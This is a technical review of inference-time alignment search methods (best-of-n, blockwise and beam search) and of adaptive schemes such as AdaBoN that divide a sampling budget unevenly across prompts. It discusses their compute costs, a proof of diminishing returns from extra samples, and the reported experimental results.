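# Adaptive allocation of search effort in best-of-n and beam-style inference-time alignment

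## Best-of-n, blockwise search and beam search, and what each costs

Inference-time alignment methods steer a language model towards responses that people prefer, or towards correct ones, without retraining it. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses. The methods use this variation by generating several candidates, scoring them with a second model and keeping the best. Most of them draw the same number of samples for every prompt and every part of a response. Adaptive allocation varies that number, for instance by drawing more candidates for a hard prompt than for an easy one, and aims to get better responses from the same amount of computation.

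The *base model* is the language model that generates the candidates, and its weights stay unchanged. The *reward model* is a learned model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained one for summaries of Reddit posts. People chose the better of two summaries of the same post, and the researchers trained the model to minimise −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where x is the post, a is the preferred summary, b is the other summary, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This training pushes the score of a above the score of b, but it constrains only the difference between scores for the same post, so equal scores on two different prompts need not mean equal quality.

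The score that the search maximises is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for *true quality*, such as correctness or human preference.

The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scores only whole summaries. A search that makes choices partway through a response needs a *process reward model*, which is meant to score unfinished responses or single reasoning steps. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained one for competition mathematics without human labels. They had the base model continue to an answer many times from each step of a solution, and used the outcomes to estimate whether the step was sound. Such a score predicts how well the base model will do if it continues from that point. Some papers use the term more loosely, for general-purpose reward models run on fragments of responses.

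### The three procedures

In best-of-n, the base model independently generates n complete responses, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The method requires only samples from the base model, so it works through a commercial interface that hides the weights and token probabilities, as Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. The paper also shows the method's main hazard, over-optimisation. On grade-school maths problems, the score of the selected answer kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

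Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used best-of-n mainly to test how far they could push a metric before human judges stopped agreeing with it. They went up to 2,048 samples and called the technique inefficient. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used it in a working system that answered questions by browsing the web. They drew 4, 16 or 64 answers per question and let a reward model choose one. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, against 58% for the same model after reinforcement learning on the same reward model. Every question got the same number of answers, which is called *uniform allocation*.

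Blockwise best-of-n chooses among candidates for each *block*, a stretch of a fixed number of tokens, instead of waiting for complete responses. The base model draws several candidates for the first block, the process reward model scores each one, and the system keeps the best. The kept block becomes the *prefix*, the unfinished response so far, and the base model draws the next candidates as continuations of it. This repeats until a kept block finishes the response. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure and a scorer trained for it. They define the ideal score of a prefix as the average final reward over the base model's possible completions. One of their training methods fits the scorer to the rewards of completed samples. Another uses the fact that the ideal score of a prefix must equal the average ideal score of its one-token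 extensions, weighted by their probability under the base model.

The length of the block sets how often the search intervenes. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that blockwise selection becomes best-of-n when the block is as long as the whole response. At the other extreme, *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses blocks of a single token. At each position, it takes the k tokens that the base model rates most likely, uses a reward model to score the text so far with each one appended, and adds a weighted version of that score to the base model's own output for the token. In its greedy form, it then appends the token with the highest sum. Average reward rose by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding on a standard set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, although the same reward model was used to guide the search and measure the result.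 GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated the guided responses better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons.

Both blockwise selection and ARGS follow one line of text and cannot return to an option they have dropped. Reward-guided beam search keeps several prefixes at once, and their number is the *beam width*. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it as alternating between generation and evaluation. In each round, the base model generates a few continuations of every surviving prefix, the process reward model scores all the extended prefixes, and the system keeps the top few. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) ranks all the extended prefixes together, so every survivor may descend from the same parent.

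Implementations differ in the unit they search over and in how they choose the final answer. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) searches over reasoning steps instead of fixed-length blocks. It draws four continuations per prefix, ends each step at a blank line and stops after 20 steps. At the end, a system can return the highest-scoring response or take a majority vote over the surviving candidates' final answers, as in one variant that *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* tests.

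The procedures can produce different results. Suppose a shop wants a two-sentence reply to a customer whose parcel is late. Each sentence is one block, and each procedure may generate six sentences.

- Best-of-3 draws three whole replies. The two promising openings happen to run into weak second sentences, and the winner, with a score of 0.6, is "Parcels are sometimes late. We have refunded your postage."
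- Blockwise selection with three candidates compares openings first. "We are sorry about the delay" scores 0.7, "Your parcel left our depot this morning" 0.6, and "Parcels are sometimes late" 0.2. The system keeps the apology and draws three second sentences for it. The best result, at 0.8, is "We are sorry about the delay. We have refunded your postage."
- Beam search with a width of two draws the apology and the depot sentence, keeps both, and draws two continuations of each. One of the four results scores 0.9: "Your parcel left our depot this morning. It should reach you tomorrow, and we have refunded your postage."

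Blockwise selection could not reach that last reply because it had dropped the opening over a difference of 0.1. Beam search kept the opening, but this left fewer draws for each opening, and on another run those two draws might both have been poor.

### Tokens, reward calls, memory and waiting time

How these procedures compare depends on which resource is measured. *Generated tokens* are all the tokens the base model produces, including those in candidates that the search discards. The number of *reward-model calls* is the number of texts the reward model scores. *Memory* matters because a language model stores intermediate results for each token it has processed, to avoid recomputing them, and every live candidate takes up space. *Waiting time* is the time from prompt to response, and it depends on how many operations must run in sequence.

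*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) describes its best-of-n and blockwise budgets as identical, but they match only in generated tokens. Best-of-n with 30 complete responses of 128 tokens generates 30 × 128 = 3,840 tokens and needs 30 reward-model calls. Blockwise search with four blocks of 32 tokens and 30 candidates per block also generates 4 × 30 × 32 = 3,840 tokens, but it needs 120 reward-model calls because it scores each candidate block separately.

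Its beam search gives each surviving prefix as many continuations as the next beam width. With a constant width of w, the first round produces w candidates and each later round produces w × w. All w candidates from the first round survive, so selection starts with the second block. A width of six over four blocks gives 6 + 36 + 36 + 36 = 114 candidate blocks, close to the blockwise search's 120, but each prefix gets six continuations instead of thirty.

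| Procedure, for one response of 128 tokens | Generated tokens | Reward-model calls | Scoring rounds, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-30 | 3,840 | 30 | 1 |
| Blockwise, 4 blocks of 32 tokens, 30 candidates each | 3,840 | 120 | 4 |
| Beam search, width 6, 4 blocks of 32 tokens | 3,648 | 114 | 4 |
| Reward-guided token search, 10 tokens scored per position | 128 | 1,280 | 128 |

The compute needed for a reward-model call depends on how much text the model has to process. The blockwise search scores texts of 32, 64, 96 and 128 tokens. If the reward model starts afresh on each call, it processes 9,600 response tokens in total, two and a half times the 3,840 of best-of-30. Khanov and colleagues describe how to avoid most of the repetition by keeping the reward model's stored results for the accepted prefix and processing only the new tokens. This reduces the blockwise total to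 3,840, but it requires a reward model that works strictly from left to right.

The size of the reward model matters at least as much as the number of calls to it. For harmlessness, Quamar and colleagues used a reward model with 0.3 billion parameters to score the output of base models with about 7 to 8 billion, so 90 additional calls added little compute. For mathematics, their process reward model had 7 billion parameters, about as many as the base models, so a count that leaves out its calls omits a substantial part of the compute.

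Blockwise selection can still be worth the extra scoring calls because it can require fewer generated tokens. Mudgal and colleagues report that it reached the same reward as best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, which scores responses on several objectives and considers the worst, found that four candidates per 16-token block beat best-of-16 on responses of up to 256 tokens. For a full-length response, the blockwise method generates 1,024 tokens and makes 64 scoring calls, while best-of-16 generates 4,096 tokens and makes 16 calls. Both results measure reward, so they don't show how much of the gain is true quality.

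The blockwise search needs the least memory. Thirty parallel responses take up space for 3,840 tokens by the time they finish. If its candidates share one stored copy of the prefix, the blockwise search holds 1,056 tokens during its last block (96 accepted tokens plus thirty candidates of 32 tokens each). The beam search of width six needs up to 1,728 on the same assumption. A system short of memory can run best-of-30 in smaller batches, but this takes longer.

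Waiting time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. The tokens of one response must be generated in order, but separate responses can be generated at the same time. With enough hardware, best-of-30 takes little longer than generating a single 128-token response, plus one round of scoring. The blockwise search also generates 128 tokens in order, but it pauses three times along the way, because the base model cannot begin the next 32-token block until the reward model has scored all thirty candidates and the system has picked one. Token-by-token search pauses at every token. However, blockwise search can show the user its first block after 32 tokens, whereas best-of-n can show nothing until every candidate is complete. Mudgal and colleagues consider this a major advantage for users who read the text as it appears.

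The delay is much larger when each decision must wait for a whole response. If a system checks each response's score before deciding whether to draw another, drawing thirty responses of 128 tokens each means generating 3,840 tokens in sequence. Parallel sampling would take only as long as generating 128 tokens.

### What "adaptive" refers to

That delay separates two kinds of method that are both called "adaptive". Quamar and colleagues use the word for a *fixed schedule*, in which the researchers set the number of candidates for each block before generation starts and no score can change it. For example, the search might draw six candidates for the first block, then three, two and one, instead of three for each. Raman, Asi and Kale (2026), in *AdaBoN*, reserve the word for *feedback-driven allocation*, which may depend on rewards already observed. By their definition, Quamar and colleagues'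 schedule is non-adaptive.

A fixed schedule adds no decisions to blockwise search and requires no computation, but it cannot adapt when a prompt departs from the pattern its designers expected. Feedback-driven allocation can adapt, but it must use some samples to detect the departure, and the samples that depend on the result have to wait for it. Raman and colleagues limit the wait by revising the allocation only once. Their method draws a small number of responses to every prompt in parallel, then uses their scores to allocate the entire remaining budget in a second parallel round. For 128-token responses, the two rounds take about as long as generating 256 tokens in sequence, regardless of how many samples the budget contains.

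A third usage refers to the length of a single response. When developers let a model "think for longer" on a hard question, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. The number of candidates can stay at one, in which case a reward model has nothing to choose between. *Process Reward Models That Think* applies the idea to the scorer, a process reward model that writes out its reasoning, by inserting phrases such as "Let me double check" to make it recheck its verdict for up to four rounds.

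Repeated revision lies between longer thinking and sampling. Snell and colleagues trained a base model to revise its own answers. It writes a sequence of attempts, each with earlier ones in its context, and a reward model can then select the best. They found that revision tended to work better on easier questions, where a first attempt is often nearly right, while harder questions could gain more from independent samples that try different approaches. Thirty successive revisions generate as many tokens as thirty parallel samples of the same length, but take about thirty times as long.

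## The argument that equal budgets waste samples

The case against uniform allocation has four premises:

- Each further sample for a prompt raises the expected best score by less than the one before.
- Prompts differ in how fast this gain falls, and so do positions within a response.
- A system can detect the differences for less than it saves by acting on them.
- The proxy reward measures what people want.

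Diminishing gains from extra samples and differences between prompts together imply that a system which draws thirty responses to every prompt uses many of them where they add almost nothing, while other prompts could still benefit from more. Diminishing gains can be proved for best-of-n. Whether prompts differ enough, and whether a system can tell them apart with little compute, depends on the prompts, the models and the size of the budget.

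### Diminishing gains and the greedy rule

The *marginal gain* is the expected rise in the best score from one more sample. Raman and colleagues prove that it can never grow as samples accumulate. Let c be the best score already in hand, let X₁, X₂ and so on be the scores of new responses, drawn independently from one distribution, and let Mₙ be the largest of c and the first n scores. A further response with score X changes the maximum only if X exceeds Mₙ, and then raises it by X − Mₙ. If (z)₊ stands for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise, the marginal gain after n samples is

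E[Mₙ₊₁] − E[Mₙ] = E[(X − Mₙ)₊].

The right-hand side is never negative, so the expected maximum never falls as n grows. The gain from each extra sample also cannot increase with n. Mₙ is at least as large as Mₙ₋₁, so a new score exceeds Mₙ by no more than it would exceed Mₙ₋₁. This holds for every set of scores, and therefore on average. The expected maximum is thus non-decreasing and concave in n for any distribution with a finite mean. For example, when scores are normally distributed, the second sample adds 0.56 standard deviations to the expected best score, the third 0.28, the fourth 0.18 and the fifth 0.13.

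The proof requires independent draws from one distribution and a system that keeps the highest-scoring one. Repeated revision does not meet the first condition, because each attempt depends on those before it. Majority voting does not meet the second, and extra samples can shift the vote towards a common wrong answer. Blockwise search meets both within a single block, where all candidates continue the same prefix. But the block it keeps changes the distribution of later blocks, so the gains at different positions do not simply add up.

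Marginal gains do add up across separate prompts. Suppose several prompts share a budget of T samples, and the aim is to maximize the sum of their expected best scores. Each sample adds one marginal gain, so no allocation can beat the sum of the T largest gains. That sum is achievable because each prompt's gains shrink with every sample, so its largest gains come first. A greedy procedure achieves it by giving each sample to the prompt with the largest next marginal gain until the budget runs out.

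Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, traces this result to 1960s operations research and states the condition that an optimal allocation satisfies. For some threshold λ, the last sample each prompt received was worth at least λ, and one more would be worth at most λ. The best split therefore equalises marginal gains as nearly as whole samples allow. If every prompt had the same gains, uniform allocation would be optimal.

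Comparing gains across prompts requires a common scale, which a reward model only partly supplies. Its training leaves an additive constant undetermined for each prompt, but that constant raises X and Mₙ equally, so it cancels out of the gain. Stretching the scale does change the gain, so if the reward model spreads one prompt's scores twice as widely as the quality of the responses warrants, the greedy rule will overestimate the gain from every sample for that prompt by a factor of two.

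The rule also counts every sample as the same amount of compute. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models and found that their responses were longer on harder problems. Moving a sample from an easy prompt to a hard one therefore tends to increase the total number of tokens generated. When response lengths differ a lot, the quantity to equalise across prompts is closer to the gain per token.

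### How much prompts can differ

Raman and colleagues illustrate how an equal split wastes samples with two prompts that get 25 samples each. A response earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The success probability is 0.95 for the easy prompt and 0.05 for the hard one. With success probability p, the chance that n responses include at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected number of prompts with at least one success is 2 − 0.05²⁵ − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 1.72. Nearly all the shortfall from 2 comes from the hard prompt, which has no success 28% of the time. Most of the easy prompt's 25 samples add almost nothing to that expected number.

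Someone who knew both success rates could apply the greedy rule directly. The easy prompt's second sample adds 0.0475 expected successes and its third only 0.0024, while the hard prompt's 48th sample still adds 0.0045. The rule therefore gives the easy prompt 2 samples and the hard one 48, for a total of 1.91 expected successes.

Raman and colleagues also give a two-stage rule that does not require knowing the success rates. It first samples ten responses to each prompt. If only one prompt has succeeded, the other gets the remaining 30 samples. If both have failed, they split the remainder equally, and if both have succeeded, the allocation of the rest doesn't matter. The easy prompt almost never fails ten times in a row, so the hard one almost always gets up to 40 attempts, and the expected total is 1.87. The table adds some variants, calculated with the same formula.

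| Rule, for 50 samples in total | Samples for the easy prompt | Samples for the hard prompt | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 25 | 25 | 1.72 |
| Ten each, then the rest to a prompt without a success | 10 | up to 40 | 1.87 |
| Five each, then the rest to a prompt without a success | 5 | up to 45 | 1.90 |
| Best fixed split, with the rates known | 2 | 48 | 1.91 |
| One at a time to each prompt without a success | usually 1 | up to 49 | 1.92 |
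| Best fixed split, with the prompts mixed up | 48 | 2 | 1.10 |

The example favours unequal allocation because extra samples stop helping the easy prompt almost immediately. A real-valued reward need not have such a ceiling. Take two prompts whose scores follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and a total of eight samples. The expected maximum of three, four and five draws from a standard bell curve is 0.85, 1.03 and 1.16. With four samples for each prompt, the sum of the expected maxima is 2 × 1.03 + 1.03 = 3.09. The best split, five for the wide distribution and three for the narrow one, gives 2 × 1.16 + 0.85 = 3.17.

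Perfect knowledge of a twofold difference in spread thus raises the total by less than 3%, and an equal split could make up the difference with roughly 5% more samples. Giving five samples to the narrow distribution and three to the wide one lowers the total to 2.86, a loss almost three times as large as the gain from choosing correctly. Savings are large only when some prompts have nearly stopped improving and others have not.

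Another sample can help less on the hardest prompts than on easier ones. Nguyen gives the marginal gain after m samples as p(1 − p)ᵐ, where p is the success rate per sample. This gain is largest when p = 1/(m + 1). After ten samples, the maximum is at a success rate of about 9%, where the next sample adds 0.035 expected successes. It adds 0.030 at 5% but only 0.001 at 0.1%, so a nearly hopeless prompt gains almost as little from another sample as one that the model solves every time.

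Nguyen's measurements on 500 competition mathematics problems show the same pattern, although the system chose answers by majority vote, without a reward model. With an average of four samples per problem, adaptive allocation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy over uniform allocation by 3.4 percentage points at the second-easiest of five difficulty levels and by 1.5 points at the hardest. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest gain, 2.4 points, came at the fourth level. Which problems benefit from extra samples therefore depends partly on the model.

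### Snell's result on difficulty, and what became of it

Snell and colleagues provided early evidence that the best use of compute depends on how difficult the problem is. They compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition mathematics problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base model and budgets of 4 to 256 responses per problem. They measured difficulty by having the base model attempt each problem 2,048 times, then sorted the problems by success rate into five equal levels.

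On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, which the paper interprets as a sign of over-optimisation. On the third and fourth levels, it consistently beat best-of-n. On the hardest level, no method made much progress. Choosing the better method for each level brought accuracy with 16 responses per problem close to what best-of-n reached with 64.

That fourfold saving came from changing the search method and its settings, not from moving samples between prompts, since every problem within a comparison had the same budget. The experiment supports the premise that prompts differ, but it does not measure what unequal budgets would gain. Nor does it show that the saving exceeds the compute needed to estimate difficulty. The 2,048 attempts per problem were eight times the largest search budget, and Snell and colleagues did not count them. A version that judged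 difficulty by the reward model's average score, without an answer key, used the same 2,048 samples. It did about as well at small budgets but lost some of its advantage at large ones.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, repeated the comparison with base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and several process reward models. For base models below 7 billion parameters, best-of-n again did better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. Between 7 and 32 billion, beam search was still best on hard problems, while a variant that runs several separate beam searches did well on the rest. At 72 billion, best-of-n did best at every level of difficulty. Liu and colleagues suggest that strong models do not need a scorer to choose their steps.

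The choice of process reward model also mattered, since some of those trained on other models' solutions guided the search so poorly that it did worse than a majority vote. Liu and colleagues also replaced the five equal-sized difficulty levels with fixed thresholds, calling a problem easy if the model solved it in more than half of its attempts and hard if it solved it in fewer than a tenth. The largest Qwen model they tested solved more than three-quarters of the problems at least 80% of the time, so with equal fifths they would have labelled problems "hard" that it nearly always got right.

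Agarwal and colleagues likewise found no method that was best across their eight models, ranging from 7 to 235 billion parameters. On contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions, widening the beam left accuracy flat or lowered it. Their beam search kept the prefixes that the base model rated most probable and used no reward model, so it tests Snell's result only indirectly. The finding that difficulty matters still holds, but the advantage of beam search on hard problems and best-of-n on easy ones now seems specific to smaller models with well-matched scorers.

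### Whether detection pays for itself

An allocator that cannot distinguish between prompts has good reason to give them equal budgets. Raman and colleagues state, without a proof, that uniform allocation is minimax optimal among allocations that ignore observed rewards, meaning that it has the best worst case. The two-prompt example suggests why. Suppose the allocator has the two success rates, 0.95 and 0.05, but no information about which prompt has which. A split of 2 and 48 yields 1.91 if the harder prompt gets the 48 samples and 1.10 if the easier one does, an average of about 1.50. The equal split yields 1.72 in both cases.

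Concavity extends this to any number of prompts. An opponent who chooses which prompt gets which reward distribution can do at least as much damage as a random assignment. Under a random assignment, every prompt has the same expected reward curve, and because that curve is concave, no split does better on average than the equal one. The equal split gives the same result under every assignment, so its worst case equals its average, and no other split has a better worst case.

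The argument applies only when nothing distinguishes the prompts in advance. It does not apply when a model predicts difficulty from a prompt's wording, or when a fixed schedule sets the budget for each block of a response, since the order of the blocks is always known. Otherwise, the system has to sample to find out how difficult a prompt is.

In the two-prompt example, learning which prompt is harder takes few samples. Ten trial responses per prompt are enough to recover almost four-fifths of the gap between the equal split and the best fixed split, and using only five recovers over nine-tenths. Drawing one response at a time for each prompt without a success beats even the best fixed split, because the easy prompt gets a second sample only if the first fails. But this rule may need 49 sequential rounds of generation, while the rule with a trial stage needs two.

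When rewards are 0 or 1, a single success is enough, but a graded reward requires an estimate of how far the upper end of the distribution extends. Raman and colleagues use three-quarters of their budget on that estimate. Repeated failures are also hard to interpret. A prompt with a success rate of 5% fails ten times in a row 60% of the time, and after those ten failures it looks the same as a prompt the model can never solve.

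Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, ran into this problem with mathematics questions that the base model had failed to solve in 16 attempts. Their basic rule, which keeps sampling every prompt without a success, did poorly because many of these questions were too hard for the model. A variant that favoured prompts with more varied answers did better. The model often gave incomplete or badly formatted responses to questions it could not solve even in 500 attempts, which made its answers to them less varied.

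The same paper bounds the possible saving. If prompt i has success rate Δᵢ, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, the basic rule needs a total budget of about the sum of 1/Δᵢ over all prompts to solve every one of them with high probability. Uniform allocation needs about the number of prompts times the largest 1/Δᵢ. For two prompts with success rates of 0.95 and 0.05, these budgets are about 21 and 40 samples. For a hundred prompts with success rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, they are about 520 and 10,000. A trial stage of m samples per prompt raises every term of the sum to at least m, so with ten trial samples per prompt, the 21 becomes 30. The requirement to solve every prompt puts uniform allocation at a disadvantage, because it must then give each prompt as many samples as the hardest one needs.

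When the goal is to maximise an average under a fixed budget, the equal split's disadvantage shrinks as the budget grows. At 50 samples per prompt in the two-prompt example, the equal split yields 1.92 expected successes, and the two-stage rule yields 1.98 if it starts with 20 trials on each prompt. The gap has fallen from 0.15 to 0.06 because the hard prompt now usually succeeds under either rule.

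The advantage stays the same, however, when measured in samples. To match the two-stage rule, the equal split needs 60% more samples per prompt at both budgets, 40 instead of 25 and 80 instead of 50. Researchers can therefore report a vanishing gain in quality and a steady saving in compute from the same method. In the graded-reward experiments of Raman and colleagues, the adaptive method even won slightly more of its comparisons as the budget grew, though a win rate doesn't measure the size of the wins.

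Nguyen's experiments show that a very small trial stage can improve accuracy. The system draws two responses to every question, stops where they agree, and divides the remaining samples evenly among the questions where they differ. Both trial responses count in the final vote, so no samples are used only to detect disagreement. With an average of four samples per question, accuracy was 2.3 points higher than with uniform allocation across five models and five benchmarks. At 16 samples, the advantage was no longer statistically significant in any setting.

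The signal takes little compute to obtain, but it is only a rough guide to how many samples a question needs. For the smallest model, Nguyen compared each question's allocation with the smallest number of samples that would have produced a correct vote, leaving out questions that 16 samples could not solve. Uniform allocation gave too few samples to 13.3% of the questions, and the adaptive rule still gave too few to 10.5%.

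All these calculations treat the scorer's judgments as correct. Zuo and Zhu assume that a response is correct exactly when its score passes a set threshold, and the concavity proof covers only the proxy reward. The argument therefore assumes that the proxy reward measures what people want. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) also objects that studies showing the benefits of search have not established when more search stops helping.

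## Dividing a budget among prompts

To move samples from one prompt to another, a system must estimate each prompt's marginal gain. It can predict the gain from the prompt's wording, estimate it from a small trial sample, or revise the estimate after every response. Prediction avoids the extra rounds of generation that the other two methods require.

### Predicting the gain from the prompt

Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, trained a small model to predict, from the prompt alone, how much each successive sample would raise the expected best score. To produce the training data, they drew many responses to each training prompt, scored them, and calculated these gains. The lightest version of the predictor is a two-layer network that reads the base model's internal representation of the prompt, which the base model computes anyway before it starts to write.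 Answers in mathematics and programming are either right or wrong, so there the predictor only has to estimate a success rate, and the gains follow by formula.

The greedy rule then divides the samples among a batch of prompts. Damani and colleagues made a second version for prompts that arrive one at a time, which sorts a set of held-out prompts into bins by predicted gain, computes a budget for each bin in advance, and gives every new prompt the budget of its bin. This version cannot guarantee that the total number of samples stays within the planned limit, because a run of unusually hard prompts would exceed it.

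On mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter base model, both versions matched uniform allocation using 25% to 50% fewer samples once the average budget reached eight samples per problem. They gained little at smaller budgets. On competition programming, both versions did much better than uniform allocation at small budgets, but the batch version did worse than uniform allocation at large ones.

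Damani and colleagues trace that failure to small errors in the predicted success rates of impossible problems. The base model failed every attempt at half of the programming problems, compared with 5% of the mathematics problems. Suppose the predictor assigns an impossible problem a 1% success rate. The greedy rule then gives that problem 146 samples before it gives a 21st sample to a problem with a 20% success rate. The binned version avoids this misallocation because it puts impossible and nearly impossible problems in the same bin, where they share one budget. It beat uniform allocation at every budget.

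Two features of these tests favoured the adaptive versions. A checker that had the right answers or the test cases picked the final response, so one correct sample was always enough to succeed. The adaptive versions could give a problem no samples and return a default such as "I don't know", while uniform allocation had to use its full share of samples on every problem.

Savings were much smaller for ordinary conversation. On real user prompts, with a reward model choosing among the responses, the predictor matched uniform allocation with 0% to 10% fewer samples. Even an allocator given the true gains would have saved only 15% to 25%, so better prediction could not have helped much more. Damani and colleagues saved 25% to 40% on a subset that combined the 10% of prompts whose scores varied least with the 10% whose scores varied most. That result shows what happens when prompts differ greatly,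 but the subset does not represent typical traffic.

The predictor's savings also have to offset the compute used to train it. For mathematics, training used 128 responses to each of about 15,000 problems, or 1.92 million responses. In the best reported case, the predictor saves eight samples per problem, half of a 16-sample budget. At that rate, it must serve 240,000 problems to save as many samples as its training required. A new base model or reward model changes the gains, so the predictor needs to be retrained.

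### Estimating the gain from a trial sample

AdaBoN, the two-round method of Raman and colleagues, needs no training. It takes a small batch of prompts and a total budget, and it works with any base model and any reward model that gives graded scores. In the main experiments, a batch has five prompts and an average of 120 samples per prompt, or 600 in total. The method has four steps:

1. **Explore.** The base model draws 90 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. This uses 450 of the 600 samples.
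2. **Estimate each prompt's reward distribution.** A *kernel density estimate* places a narrow bell curve on each of the 90 scores and averages the curves into one smooth density.
3. **Simulate further draws.** The program picks one of the 90 scores at random and adds a little bell-curve noise, which produces one imaginary score. It repeats this to find the expected best score after one more sample, two more, and so on up to 150.
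4. **Assign the rest.** The greedy rule hands out the remaining 150 samples one at a time on the basis of these simulated gains. The base model then generates all 150 in parallel, and the system returns the best of all the responses to each prompt.

In symbols, the estimated density at a score x is

f(x) = (1/dh) Σⱼ φ((x − Rⱼ)/h),

where d is the number of trial scores, Rⱼ is the j-th score, φ is the standard bell curve, and h is the width of each small curve. Scott's rule, a standard formula, sets h to the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by d to the power −1/5. For 90 scores, h is about 0.41 standard deviations. If Z₁, …, Zₖ are k imaginary scores drawn from f, the value of k further samples is

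V(k) = E[max(R₁, …, R_d, Z₁, …, Zₖ)].

The program estimates V(k) by averaging 1,024 simulations, without calling the base model. Estimation and allocation together took about 0.08 seconds per batch, while generating the responses took minutes.

V(k) includes the real scores from the trial, so the allocation depends on how lucky a prompt's trial samples were as well as on how widely its scores vary. Suppose two prompts have the same bell-shaped distribution of scores, but the best trial score is two standard deviations above the mean for the first and three for the second. One more sample would raise the best score by an average of about 0.0085 standard deviations for the first prompt and 0.0004 for the second, a more than twentyfold difference. AdaBoN would send the remaining samples to the first prompt even though neither prompt is harder.

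The method's weak point is its estimate of the upper tail. After 90 draws, only a score above the best one so far can help, and the trial contains no such scores, so the method has to extrapolate from the scores just below. Raman and colleagues compared the kernel estimate with a single fitted bell curve and a skewed one. The kernel estimate did best for most combinations of models and prompts. In the worst case, AdaBoN with the skewed curve won only 43% of its comparisons with uniform allocation, so relying on a bad estimate of the tail can be worse than ignoring the scores.

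The share of the budget spent on exploration mattered less. Raman and colleagues tried 60%, 70%, 75% and 80%, and choosing the best share for each pair of models improved the median win rate by at most 0.01 over using 75% for every pair.

### AdaBoN's results

The experiments used 12 pairs of models, combining four base models with three reward models, all with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, and from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which both include prompts that test for harmful responses. The researchers drew 50 batches of five prompts from each collection and ran each batch 100 times.

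The main measure is the *batch win rate*, the share of runs in which AdaBoN's best scores for the five prompts add up to more than those of uniform allocation with the same number of samples. A tie counts as half a win, so 0.50 means no advantage.

| Prompts | Median batch win rate, weakest to strongest pair | Batches with a win rate above 0.50, by pair |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.54 to 0.62 | 76% to 100% |
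| HH-RLHF | 0.53 to 0.60 | 54% to 98% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.49 to 0.61 | 38% to 98% |

The advantage is consistent but modest. Some batches reached win rates of 0.70, but a rate estimated from 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.05. Among 50 batches with a true rate of 0.60, chance alone would put the highest estimated rate near 0.70.

AdaBoN's advantage over uniform allocation nearly disappears for a single prompt. In 51% to 52% of cases on AlpacaEval, its best response to a given prompt scored at least as high as the best response under uniform allocation. Most users in a batch would see no difference, because AdaBoN improves the batch's total by moving samples from some prompts to others.

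Larger batches produced higher win rates. For the Qwen base model with a reward model built on Mistral, the median rose from 0.56 with three prompts to 0.60 with five and 0.74 with twenty. Much of this rise would occur even if the gain per prompt stayed the same, because chance has less effect on a total over more prompts. This alone would lift a win rate of 0.60 at five prompts to about 0.69 at twenty. The rest may come from having more prompts to move samples between.

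AdaBoN gained least when the reward distributions were *left-skewed*, meaning that most scores are near the top, with a long tail of poor responses below. After 90 draws from such a distribution, the best score is already close to the ceiling, so more draws would add little for any prompt in the batch. Raman and colleagues conclude that an equal split is then close to optimal. They found left-skewed distributions for most prompts when a reward model called ArmoRM scored Qwen's responses. That pair had the lowest median win rate on AlpacaEval, 0.54, and its median on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.49, no better than uniform allocation.

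The researchers also tried a simpler rule that uses the same trial stage but divides the remaining samples in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's trial scores. Its median win rates against uniform allocation were 0.48 to 0.50, so the trial stage used three-quarters of the budget without improving the allocation. The standard deviation is a poor guide, probably because it grows with the number of very bad responses, which best-of-n discards anyway, and doesn't reflect how good the best response already is.

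### Whether AdaBoN matches budgets 20% larger

Raman and colleagues also report that AdaBoN performs as well as uniform allocations with 20% more samples. They measured this with *expected survival time*. In each run, this is the largest N, up to 240, for which AdaBoN with an average of 120 samples per prompt does at least as well as a uniform allocation with N samples per prompt. The medians on AlpacaEval were 148 to 153, or 23% to 28% above 120.

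However, uniform allocation with 120 samples also gets a survival time of about 148 under the definition as printed, which takes both allocations' scores from the same list of draws for each prompt. The following arithmetic is not in the paper and assumes that no two scores tie. Against a rival with 120 samples or fewer, the uniform allocation always does at least as well because its draws include all of the rival's, which contributes 120 to its survival time. Against a rival with N > 120 samples, it does as well only if, for all five prompts, the best of the N draws is among the first 120, which has probability (120/N)⁵. Adding up these probabilities from N = 121 to N = 240 gives about 28, for a total of about 148.

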